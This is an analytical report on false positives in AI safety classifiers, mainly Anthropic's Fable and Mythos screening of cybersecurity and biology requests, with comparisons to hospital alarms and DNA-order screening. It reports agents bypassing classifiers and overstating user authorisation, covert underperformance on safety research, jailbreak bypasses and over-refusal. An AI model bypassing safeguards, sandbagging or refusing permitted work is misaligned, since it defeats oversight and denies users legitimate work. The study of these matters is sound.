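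Some blocks of defensive work are deliberate. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, but not in compiled programs, the form in which most commercial software is delivered. Anthropic reasons that attackers more often work without the source code. A company that wants to check software it has bought usually doesn't have the source code either, so the same rule will block its request.

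Safeguards have also interrupted independent tests of current agents. *Permission Denied* (2026) gave coding agents 89 tasks under three sets of security rules. Providers' safeguards intervened in 98 trials, all on 16 of the tasks, and most of those interventions ended the trial. Of the trials that ended this way and were counted as failures, 51 were on tasks known to be solvable, so the safeguards may have prevented up to 51 successes. *MobileCybench* (2026), which tests agents' ability to find vulnerabilities, found blocks in 66 runs by two Claude Code agents. Those runs make up 14% of the available transcripts from all five agents tested, so the share for those two agents is higher. Researchers who want to measure skill alone can avoid the problem by using the providers' verification programmes, as *ExploitGym* (2026) did.

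A model that refuses more often doesn't necessarily refuse the right tasks. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 20 tasks involving simple practice servers that appeared under the addresses of real websites. Four of the models refused at least 99% of the time, although the targets were harmless. On a second set of tasks, which used real websites to which the researchers had added vulnerable pages, six of the eight refused 5% of the time or less. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every task in the first set and none in the second.

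The wording of the requests differed between the two sets, so the targets alone don't explain the reversal. But the agents could examine each target before acting, and they looked, inferred that the site was live and refused in only 18 of 800 runs. Jones and colleagues conclude that agents should base the decision on what they find at the target as well as on what the user says. They propose that agents always refuse to attack government, healthcare, power and transport systems, always allow attacks on obvious practice targets, and judge everything else by context. Under that rule, agents would refuse to attack a hospital's systems even for the hospital's own security tester.

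### Did refusals cost the defenders anything?

The competition scored every team, which gave Campbell and colleagues a rare chance to compare refusals with performance. They write in their methods section that they calculated the correlation between teams' refusal rates and scores, but they don't report it in the results or the appendix. Their claim that refusals give attackers an advantage therefore rests on argument rather than on reported results.

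A correlation would have been hard to interpret anyway. Struggling teams may ask more desperate questions, and strong teams may ask more technical ones that sound like attacks. A better test would be to randomly assign some teams a model that refuses less often, then compare how well the two groups kept their systems running.

The nearest available evidence concerns AI agents. In *Abliterated, but Better?*, Zabihi and Pelaseyed (2026) found that open models altered by third parties to refuse less did not consistently perform better on authorised security tasks. The alterations may have damaged the models in other ways, so the result doesn't show that refusals are harmless. It does suggest that a refusal rate is a poor estimate of lost work.

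### Judging the content of a request

If a model can't verify who is asking, it could concentrate on what the request would accomplish. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, propose a way to do this. Most of them work at Irregular, an AI security company, and the UK's AI Security Institute partly funded the work. Experts rate each request on five dimensions while ignoring the user's stated purpose:

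- *Offensive action contribution* is how much of an attack the model would carry out by complying.
- *Offensive risk* is how much harm that attack could do, and how likely the harm is.
- *Technical complexity* is the level of expertise in the model's answer.
- *Defensive benefit* is how much the answer could improve someone's security.
- *Expected frequency for legitimate users* is how often honest people ask for this kind of thing.

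Two of the paper's examples show how the ratings work. In one, a user wants a review of a company's domain-name settings and suggestions for safer ones. In the other, the user wants the model to collect stored files that may contain passwords and then erase the access records.

| Dimension | Review of settings | Collecting password files |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | None or almost none | Meaningful |
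| Offensive risk | Medium | Medium |
| Technical complexity | Practitioner (3–10 years' experience) | Apprentice (1–3 years) |
| Defensive benefit | Significant | Limited |
| Expected frequency | Quite uncommon | Low |

Both requests are unusual and have similar risk, but the first gives an attacker almost no help and a defender a lot. An organisation can base a policy on such ratings. The strictest of the paper's three sample policies allows only requests with low risk and at least moderate defensive benefit, so it would refuse even the review of settings, which the other two would allow.

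Linder and colleagues object to banning topics because the same technique can serve an administrator or an intruder. They compare two requests to make software start automatically, one on a Windows computer and the other on a type of network device. Standard catalogues of attack techniques put both in the same category, although the first is a routine need and the second is rarer and riskier. Anthropic also looks beyond topic, sorting cyber activity into prohibited, high-risk dual-use, low-risk dual-use and benign, according to IT Brief. The five ratings would make the reasons for such sorting easier to inspect.

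Linder and colleagues think models should judge a request by the action it asks for rather than the user's stated intent, because users can lie. Three leading models refused the password-file request when it came with an openly malicious introduction and complied when it didn't, though the action was identical. Disregarding stated intent seems right when users profess good intentions, which are easy to invent. But honest users have little reason to say they mean harm, so a policy that disregards such admissions ignores useful evidence.

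Attackers can split a harmful project into small requests that each look innocent. Linder and colleagues acknowledge this and say that providers also need to monitor whole series of requests. They concede that the ratings are partly subjective. Their experts disagreed about how much skill one request needed and found it especially hard to agree on how often legitimate users make a given request. A low frequency rating can also count against people whose legitimate work is unusual, such as researchers looking for new kinds of attack.

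The framework can't distinguish a hired tester from an intruder who sends the same request, so it will still block some in-scope requests however good the ratings are. Linder and colleagues have not tested whether it would reduce false refusals. A good first test would be to have experts rate the competition prompts alongside a set of malicious requests, then compare each sample policy's decisions with what the models did.

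## AI safeguards in public use, and what blocked users did

The record of safeguards in public use comes closer than benchmark tests to showing what blocked users do next. It is most complete for Anthropic, which tightened its screening of Claude in April and June 2026 and loosened parts of it in August and September. The tighter screening clearly blocked a lot of legitimate work. Evidence of how blocked users responded is mostly anecdotal, and none of it shows that false positives made anyone less safe.

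### Complaints about Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on April 16, 2026, and users soon complained about blocked work. According to SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*, which summarises reporting by The Register, Claude Code users filed more than 30 complaints that month, and complaints had risen steeply since October 2025. The blocked work included ordinary software development, computational structural biology and teaching material for security courses. Some customers with an exemption for approved security work found that it did not apply when they used Anthropic's API.

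Thirty complaints can't give a false positive rate, because they don't include the number of harmless requests that went through. Most blocked users probably never file a report, and a growing product attracts more complaints even if its filter stays the same.

Cursor, a code editor that offers models from several developers, could compare errors across many customers. A reply on Cursor's behalf in the forum thread *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy* said the new filter was noticeably stricter than the one for Opus 4.6 and produced many false positives on legitimate code. Cursor had an interest in showing that it wasn't at fault, but SC Media's examples suggest the same thing.

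In a second thread, *Opus 4.7 "blocked under Anthropic's Usage Policy"*, a user reported that every action triggered the block on an internal software project that had run for weeks on Opus 4.6. The filter was probably reacting to something in every request. Code editors usually add their own instructions to what the user types, and Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters*, a help page for an earlier model, lists long or complex instructions as something that can cause false flags. If the editor's instructions caused the block, rewording the request wouldn't have helped.

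Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) describes weeks of complaints that Opus 4.6 had quietly become worse, so users who gave up on Claude in April may have left because of its filters, its quality or both.

### Fable 5 and the deliberate block on biology

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9 with much broader blocks, this time on purpose. It gave a small group of vetted partners the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, called Mythos 5, and released Fable 5 to everyone else. Fable 5's classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to collect its answers to train a rival model. When they flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice.

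Anthropic gave two reasons for blocking most of biology. It had long used classifiers to stop a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but it now worried that well-resourced attackers would seek help with risky research outside that set. Its models had also become better at practical science. In one test, Mythos-class models with no training for the task beat specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used to deliver gene therapies. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

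According to Anthropic, waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months for everyone, including people who never ask about biology. The blogger Zvi points out in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that blocked users could still use Opus 4.8 on the same terms as before. The policy withheld an improvement from biologists but didn't take away a tool they already had, which should have limited the number who left in frustration.

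The fallback gives people another reason to stay, since an answer from a weaker model is usually better than none. It also keeps them on a system where Anthropic stores all traffic for 30 days to look for misuse, so Anthropic can still see the activity of an attacker who accepts the weaker answers. But tasks can still fail despite the fallback. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model* reports that some sessions stopped midway. Fable 5 scored zero on every task where a safeguard intervened in two sets of automated tasks that Anthropic used to test it.

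Anthropic's early data showed fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions. For biologists the share must have been far higher, because the company was blocking most of their field. The figure also can't be compared directly with the 0.05% of traffic that Cunningham and colleagues reported for an earlier classifier, because a session can contain many requests. If every session had 40 requests and each affected session had one fallback, 5% of sessions would be 0.125% of requests.

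The broad classifiers made misuse harder. In tests without evasion attempts, they kept Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive hacking tasks. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, and found none. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial. These results are for the whole system, so they don't show how much of the protection came from blocking harmless requests.

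Security specialists complained immediately. Rob T. Lee, head of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told CSO that Fable 5 had passed routine work on incident response, detection and forensics to the older model. *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité* describes similar frustration over simple code analysis. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that even Andrej Karpathy, who had just joined Anthropic, found the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

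### Safeguards that users couldn't see

Anthropic disclosed in Fable 5's 319-page system card that one safeguard would deliberately weaken the model's answers to requests about building cutting-edge AI models, without telling the user. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. The safeguard targeted AI development rather than biology or hacking, but a developer could use the same method in any content screen.

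The policy drew strong criticism, including from people who usually side with Anthropic on safety. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called it "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, wrote that it greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype that companies use to justify monopolies. About a day after the launch, Anthropic apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible, with the same fallback to Opus 4.8 as in biology and cybersecurity.

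Anthropic had hidden the safeguard partly to avoid false positives. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which the company explained that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time, while a hidden one can be narrower. The argument has some merit, because attackers learn from every visible block that an attempt has failed. When Anthropic made the safeguard visible, it warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

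Silently degrading answers is a separate problem from over-flagging, and a worse one for the person affected. A scientist who is visibly blocked knows she lacks an answer, and she can report the mistake, ask for an exemption or use another tool. If she gets a deliberately weakened answer, she may unknowingly build on it. She also can't appeal a decision she doesn't know about, so the developer loses the complaints that would reveal its errors. Anthropic expected very few false positives from the hidden safeguard, but users had no way to check.

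Hidden limits also give users reason to doubt answers that the safeguard has not changed. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are poor for ordinary reasons. In a million answers, that is about 10,000, compared with about 300 made poor by the safeguard at Anthropic's estimate of 0.03%. A user who blames a poor answer on the safeguard would be wrong about 97% of the time, and would never find out. The Context (2026) describes confusion on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, where users argued over whether Fable 5 notified users when it switched to the weaker model. Some had seen clear notices, but these were not evidence about the hidden safeguard.

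A model can also underperform silently even when no policy requires it to. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of graded items on coding tasks framed as safety research, compared with about 16% on matched tasks framed as capabilities research, and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this.

### A tighter classifier and written rules

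On June 12 the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding.

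The new block seems to have kept very little from attackers. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also said the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work. Programmers therefore got more false flags so that Fable 5 would refuse something that other models would do. Anthropic presumably had little choice if it wanted the controls lifted, but the episode gives other developers a reason to block too much, because a wide block is safer for a company if a government may react strongly to a minor bypass.

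Users complained after the relaunch too. *Disappointment Follows the Relaunch of Claude Fable 5* describes users who triggered a fallback by asking for a scan for unused lines of code. Programmers using C, C++ and Rust seemed to be affected most. Words such as "unsafe" in a file could trigger it, even though "unsafe" is an ordinary keyword in Rust. These are users' reports, mostly from Reddit, but they are consistent with Anthropic's warning that the new classifier would interrupt routine coding.

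Soon afterwards Anthropic published its written rules for cybersecurity requests, which makes it possible to say what kind of block a user has met.

| Tier | Examples | Intended response in Fable 5 | What a block on a legitimate user is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block | In-scope block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts | In-scope block |
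| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin | False positive accepted in advance |
| Benign | Debugging, log analysis, incident response, taking malware apart to study it | Allow | False positive |

Under these rules, the incident-response work that Lee described is benign, so rerouting it was an error or part of the safety margin. Anthropic deliberately blocks professionals who test a company's defences by breaking in. It acknowledges that defenders also regularly use a few of the techniques in the prohibited tier, but it blocks those techniques because attackers use them often and they can do great harm.

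The safety margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks. If the classifier started blocking exactly where requests become harmful, a small error would let a harmful request through. With a margin, a user who gets slightly past the boundary gets answers only to requests that were probably harmless, which is how Anthropic interpreted the Amazon case. Narrowing the margin to reduce false positives would remove some of this protection.

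One of the written rules looks especially hard for a classifier to apply. Anthropic meant to block searches for flaws that only Fable 5 could find and allow searches for flaws that other models could also find. But a user who asks for a check of her program doesn't know what flaws it contains, and the classifier has to judge her request without that information. The rule also depends on what competitors' models can do, so the same request could move from the high-risk tier to the low-risk tier as those models improve. If Anthropic is slow to update the classifier, blocks that were once justified become false positives.

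### What the August and September cuts measured

On August 7 Anthropic announced that it had cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. It had rewritten the classifier's *constitution*, the rules that separate permitted from restricted biology, and described harmless uses in much more detail. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes. Anthropic then produced new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork should now get through far more often. Flagged requests also went to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8, so the remaining fallbacks probably inconvenienced users less.

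The 85% figure roughly shows how indiscriminate the launch version was. If the new classifier still catches everything Anthropic wants to block, at most about 15% of the earlier fallbacks involved such content. The other 85% were deliberate in June, when the company was blocking nearly all biology, but would count as false positives under the August rules.

The 85% reduction in flagged requests doesn't measure how many dangerous requests now pass. If the launch version flagged 100,000 biology requests, ten of them dangerous, and the new version flags 15,000, the reduction is 85% whether those 15,000 include all ten dangerous requests or only five. Anthropic's statement that the classifier still "generally" works is reassuring, but the company gave no rate. To show that the update didn't reduce safety, it would need to run both versions on the same harmful requests, including disguised ones,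 and publish the share that each version caught.

Fable 5.1 followed on September 1. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Part of the reduction came from the policy change described earlier, which allows users to search for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled programs. The policy previously depended on how hard a flaw was to find, which is much harder for a classifier to determine than whether a program is compiled. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier also fired less often on work in the benign tier.

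The evidence about misses is better for cybersecurity than for biology. Fable 5.1's classifiers got the maximum score on Anthropic's set of harmful cybersecurity requests, so the company didn't reduce false flags by letting obvious attacks through. But the classifiers could have become slightly worse at catching attacks and still got that score. If the set had 300 examples, catching them all would still be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 1%. Attackers may also try methods that the test's writers didn't think of.

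### Fable 5.2 and its competitors

Fable 5.2, released on November 9, still has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) directs organisations with legitimate needs in those fields to the company's recently expanded verification programmes.

OpenAI has a similar scheme for security work, called Trusted Access for Cyber. The Context compares it with Anthropic's programme and describes an industry default of "distrust", in which users prove who they are before they get the strongest capabilities. In the benchmarks described earlier, OpenAI and Google also relied on filters, while nearly all refusals from xAI's Grok 4.6 came from the model itself. Those benchmarks used chosen prompts, so they can't rank the companies by how often each interrupts real customers.

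Users blocked by Fable 5.2 could switch to GPT-6.2 Astra and lose fairly little capability. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) found the two models roughly tied on an index that combines many benchmarks, although Fable 5.2 did clearly better on tasks from Epoch's own work.

### Switching, rewording and leaving

Evidence about what blocked users did falls into three grades: measured evidence from records of behaviour, self-reported evidence from people's accounts of their own conduct, and anecdotal evidence from single or second-hand stories.

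The evidence that people switched models is anecdotal. In its April reply, Cursor advised a blocked customer to try GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the other thread, someone recommended moving to a provider with a different view of safety. Neither post shows that anyone took the advice. In September Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests to different developers' models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its interventions. Perla can see which models many customers use, but his company benefits when they want more than one.

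Even if many programmers did switch, safety may not have declined. Customers who followed Cursor's advice and chose Sonnet 4.6 would still have been using an Anthropic model, and those who chose GPT-5 would have been using a model from another developer with its own safeguards.

Rewording a blocked request is often permitted, much like using the override button in hospital software. On its help page for Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic advises people with legitimate questions to rephrase them, add context, send feedback or continue with the older Sonnet 4. The page doesn't report how many people do so. Anthropic encourages users to explain their purpose, but it also suggests that they avoid mentioning biology where they can, which makes honest users harder to tell from attackers.

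The only measured evidence concerns an AI agent. While monitoring its own internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to complete the user's task, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Together with even rarer cases in which it started helper agents without permission checks, these made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. Anthropic doesn't say whether the classifiers had blocked something harmless. But studies of human users would miss this kind of workaround, because an agent may bypass a safeguard without its user asking it to or knowing about it.

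None of these accounts includes a count of cancelled subscriptions, and such a count would be hard to interpret. Customers lost Fable 5 altogether for almost three weeks in June, and after July 7 many subscribers needed separate credits to keep using it. Either could have led someone to cancel. The accounts also don't include the number of legitimate users who moved to open models with few restrictions, though the benchmark results for DeepSeek-V3.1 show that such models exist.

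Unapproved AI use at work is even harder to detect. The theory of shadow security predicts that an employee whose company pays only for Claude may turn to a personal account with another provider after a block. Anthropic would see only that she had stopped asking, and her employer might see nothing, even if she had pasted confidential code into the other service. Sharing the code would be a loss of security, though of a different kind from the one dual-use screening exists to prevent.

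Self-reported evidence would have to come from surveys of biologists and security staff. Lee and other critics described how safeguards had disrupted their work, but not what they did next. A useful survey would ask respondents about their most recent block and what they did right after it, because people tend to answer general questions with general complaints. Nurses' answers about silencing alarms varied enormously with the wording of the question.

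A developer could get better evidence from its own logs. Classifiers usually score each request and block those above a threshold. Users whose requests scored just above it should closely resemble users whose requests scored just below, except that only the first group was blocked. If the first group used the product less over the following month, or reworded more of its later requests, the block would be the likely cause. The developer could detect displacement this way without relying on users to admit it, but couldn't tell where the missing users had gone.

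### Scientists who hid their purpose

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) contains the most serious evidence of concealment by people with legitimate jobs. The report covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and its section on biological misuse includes working scientists who hid the purpose of their work and got round Anthropic's safeguards. At first sight, this is what critics of over-flagging predict.

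But the scientists' intentions are unknown, and some of the safeguards were regional bans. A scientist in a banned region has to hide her location no matter how accurate the biology classifier is. Another may have wanted help that Anthropic deliberately withholds from everyone it hasn't verified, in which case the block she evaded was intended. A third may have had something dangerous in mind. The cases would support the claim that false flags cause concealment only if someone hid a harmless purpose because a false flag had stopped her earlier, and they don't show that anyone did.

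Anthropic also says that the cases aren't typical of misuse, describing them as the most notable and novel activity it found. They can therefore show that scientists sometimes conceal their work, but not how often. They leave out scientists who disguised their questions successfully, because Anthropic could only include concealment it noticed.

The August update offers a way to test whether false flags drove people to disguise their work. It allowed many more everyday and clinical questions but kept the block on virology, toxicology and molecular design. If false flags were the cause, disguises should have become less common among users whose questions were newly permitted and stayed about as common among those whose questions were still blocked. The rate among users in banned regions shouldn't have changed much either way. Anthropic has traffic from before and after the change, but the comparison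 would require identifying disguised requests reliably, which is difficult.

### Attackers and weaker screens

Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or Mythos models in the cases it reported, apart from one attempt at illicit distillation. In the other cases, attackers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Fable 5's strict safeguards may have kept attackers away, but there are other possible explanations. Fable 5 was available for only about two of the nine months covered, and it cost more than the other models. Attackers may also have misused it without Anthropic noticing.

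Some attackers used other people's access to AI services. In one case, criminals stole a company's key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen attacks using AI rise markedly since September, as attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access. The agency considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not a new kind of attack.

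Some dangerous activity therefore already happens outside the strictest screens, but this doesn't show that false flags drove it there. An attacker may choose an open model because it is cheap or unmonitored, and more accurate classifiers would change neither. An attacker who buys resold access, by contrast, still uses a screened model under someone else's name. The classifier can block the request, but checking the account holder's identity may not help.

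Legitimate users who leave could still make matters worse by supporting services that attackers also use, as might happen with DNA suppliers. This effect is probably weaker for open AI models in the short run, because anyone with a copy of a published model can keep running it, even if every legitimate user returns to Claude. Frustrated users could matter more for the next generation of open models, if their demand persuades developers to keep building them or investors to keep funding them.

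## Attempts to cut false flags and what followed

If false flags make people neglect or avoid a safeguard, removing some of them should change how people behave. Attempts to do this are the best test of the claim, provided they measure more than the number of flags, since switching a monitor off would also eliminate its false alarms. A good trial would also record whether people responded better to the remaining flags or did more of their work through the safeguard, and whether the revised screen missed anything that harmed someone. The 85% cut that Anthropic reported for the rewrite of Fable 5's biology classifier doesn't meet this standard, because it measures only the number of flags.

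### Fewer alarms in intensive care

Simple measures can remove a lot of hospital alarms. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* cites research in which monitors waited before sounding a low-oxygen alarm. A 15-second delay cut these alarms by about 50%, and a 19-second delay by about 70%, but every genuine low-oxygen alarm also comes later. In another study it cites, nurses replaced patients' electrodes every day, and alarms per bed fell by 47% on one unit and 44% on another. The number of critical alarms stayed the same, which suggests that the change didn't remove important alarms.

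Those results cover only alarms, but the study that cites them also measured nurses' behaviour. Researchers watched 60 intensive care nurses at a large hospital in southern Iran for 100 hours, then ran workshops on preparing patients' skin for electrodes, adjusting alarm limits and using delays. After a two-week adjustment period, they watched for another 100 hours.

| | Before training | After training |
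|---|---|---|
| All alarms | 694 | 522 |
| False alarms | 552 (79.5%) | 255 (48.9%) |
| True or technical alarms | 142 (20.5%) | 267 (51.1%) |
| Alarms a nurse responded to | 299 (43.1%) | 324 (62.1%) |
| Alarms nobody responded to | 298 (42.9%) | 175 (33.5%) |
| Effective responses | 270 (38.9%) | 245 (46.9%) |

False alarms fell by half and nurses became more attentive, which looks like what the cry-wolf theory predicts, but part of the improvement is a change in who responded. Nursing assistants, technicians and cleaners responded to 97 alarms before the training and 23 afterwards, so the share of alarms that anyone responded to rose less steeply, from 57% to 66%.

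The last row of the table is more worrying because effective responses fell in number, though they rose as a share of alarms, while true and technical alarms nearly doubled. Before the training, the 270 effective responses could have covered all 142 true and technical alarms. Afterwards, there were 245 effective responses and 267 such alarms, so at least 22 of these alarms got a late or inadequate response, or none. The nurses probably didn't become worse at handling real alarms, but the published tables can't rule this out because they don't separate responses to true alarms from responses to false ones.

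The workshops also taught nurses about the dangers of ignoring alarms, so even a clear improvement could have come from the teaching rather than the quieter unit. The study had no comparison group, and the second set of patients may have been sicker, which would help explain the extra true alarms. Observers timed responses, but the results tables do not include those times or the number of patients harmed. A cleaner trial would change the monitor settings on some units without holding workshops, then compare response times to real emergencies with those on unchanged units.

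### Quicker checks on DNA customers

A DNA company can also make each flag easier to handle without reducing the number of flags. Acelas, Palya and colleagues tested this in *AI-Assisted Customer Screening for DNA Synthesis Orders* (2026), the source of the costs of $14.04 and $1.18 per customer mentioned earlier. They wrote 41 customer profiles and paired each with a simulated order for a sequence of concern. Human screeners and five language models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4, MiniMax M2 and GLM 4.6) then ran the usual customer checks, looked for relevant patents, and checked whether each email address belonged to the customer's institution.

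Gemini 2.5 Pro did best when it could search databases of publications and sanctions, with an overall pass rate of 90%, compared with about 80% for the human screeners. The sample had only 41 customers, so the gap is uncertain, but the models were at least competitive. Gemini was also the second cheapest of the five models, so higher prices did not bring better results.

Checking a customer normally costs about ten times as much per order as screening the sequence. AI assistance cuts the cost of the check by a factor of about 12, from $14.04 to $1.18, which would make the two costs roughly equal. Most of the saving is in human time. At the study's rate of $54 an hour, $14.04 pays for about 16 minutes of a screener's work. Gathering the information by AI cost $0.23 on average, which leaves about $0.95, or roughly one minute, for a person to read the result and decide whether to ship.

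Acelas and colleagues sensibly want a person to keep making the decision, but a minute is little time to find a mistake in a report that is usually right. Reviewers may start to trust the report, as operators trust that nothing is wrong when an alarm is silent. A company could test for this by putting errors into some of the reports and counting how many its reviewers notice.

The models also made some systematic mistakes. Those with access to specialist databases ran fewer ordinary web searches and so missed patents and news articles. The screening also missed suspicious email addresses more often for Chinese customers, largely because researchers in China more often use personal accounts. These misses weakened the screening without burdening anyone, but a company that responded by flagging every personal address would burden honest Chinese scientists.

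The new tool would be a good test of the compliance budget theory, because it reduces the effort per flag and leaves the share of false flags unchanged. If companies that never screened start screening once the check costs about a dollar, effort was part of what deterred them. The study measured accuracy and cost, so it doesn't show whether more companies would screen.

### Exemption tokens for approved laboratories

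SecureDNA, the free screening system described earlier, can let approved laboratories skip the customer check by using a permit called an exemption token. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* gives the example of a laboratory that needs DNA from dangerous strains of bird flu to develop a poultry vaccine.

1. A researcher selects the organisms or genes from a list, or uploads the exact sequences. Software can also extract them from the research plan that the laboratory has already registered with its institution.
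2. The institution's biosafety officer approves the request and signs it electronically. The officer's authority to sign comes from a national biosafety body, which in turn gets it from the SecureDNA Foundation.
3. The head of the laboratory issues certificates to its members.
4. A member places an order with the token, her certificate and a physical security key that costs $20 to $30, or a one-time code.
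5. The system lets the listed sequences through, provided that they go to the laboratory's registered address. It also notifies the head of the laboratory, the biosafety officer and the institution's legal contact.

The vaccine laboratory's token would not cover sequences unique to the 1918 pandemic strain, which needs separate permission.

The tokens deal with in-scope blocks, which a more accurate database can't remove. They also move the decision to somebody who knows the laboratory and its work. A thief would need several things at once, and the DNA would still go to the victim's address. The system protects much less against a member of an approved laboratory who intends harm, although three people would get a message about the order. Researchers without a biosafety officer can buy vetting from a commercial service. The paper describes working software rather than a trial in laboratories,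 so it is still unknown whether tokens keep scientists with suppliers that screen.

### How a security team gets verified access

AI developers have adopted a similar idea. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the safeguards on its generally available models "block most cyber work", and offers professionals a way round them in three tiers. (A *red team* attacks its own organisation's or a client's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses.)

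| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it covers | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming reported flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Users allowed | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
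| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but running late | None |

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the process:

1. **Application.** The applicant needs a paid account and applies either as an individual or on behalf of an organisation, describing the security work and how Claude will help.
2. **Identity.** An individual shows a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number.
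3. **Security.** Organisations confirm that they protect their logins and replace their API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach the model, at least every seven days. The two higher tiers add requirements such as background checks and company-controlled devices.
4. **Evidence of expertise.** A red team supplies proof such as professional certifications, published research or a redacted test report. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government.
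5. **Activation.** On most products, approval does nothing until an administrator assigns the access to particular users. Anthropic's help page includes the question "I'm approved. Why am I still blocked?"

Approval loosens only the cybersecurity safeguards and leaves those in other fields, such as virology, unchanged. Extortion, mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working) and physical damage remain prohibited in every tier, as does any request with a stated malicious intent. Anthropic also warns that the safeguards may still block some work that an approved user's tier allows.

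The lowest tier covers incident response and malware analysis, which the July rules for Fable 5 classed as benign. Asking an analyst for her passport is a poor way to fix a classifier that mistakenly blocks her permitted work. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) describes a similar case from April. Helton had asked Claude Code to look for interesting patterns in new configuration options for git, a common tool for tracking changes to code, and the refusal included a link to the verification form. Verified access makes sense for in-scope blocks, but using it to fix classifier errors as well leaves users to do the work of correcting them.

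### Access for life scientists

Biology has separate programmes. By the time Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 in September, it had enrolled the first participants in its Life Sciences Verification Program, which it developed with the US government. Members get the model with safeguards meant for professional research and development, while other users' questions about such work go to a less capable Opus model. At first Mythos 5.1 was available only to certain US organisations. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* now invites life-science researchers to apply.

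OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. The institution must request an application from its OpenAI account representative, so scientists can't apply on their own. OpenAI reviews the institution's biosafety and security controls and its planned work. For approved institutions, OpenAI's models may give more detailed answers in dual-use areas but still block help with weapons. OpenAI admits that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers, but it gives no figures.

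In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter and Butchello (2026) propose tiered access for specialised biology models too. They argue that managed access keeps malicious users out and gives the provider a basis for overseeing how approved users work with the tool. If a scientist gives up after an ordinary refusal and goes elsewhere, the provider never learns who she was, so it can neither vet her nor oversee her work.

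### Did approval change what people did?

Enrolment figures are scarce. eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners* reports that Project Glasswing, Anthropic's separate programme for organisations that protect critical software, included roughly 200 organisations in more than 15 countries in June. For the larger Cyber Verification Program, the best public sign of demand is the delay in Red Team reviews.

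Approving an account removes blocks at least sometimes. AppSec Santa (2026) describes getting a different response to the same request about a worm, a program that spreads by itself, after Anthropic approved the account. This is one user's experience, and it doesn't show what the user would have done if the block had stayed.

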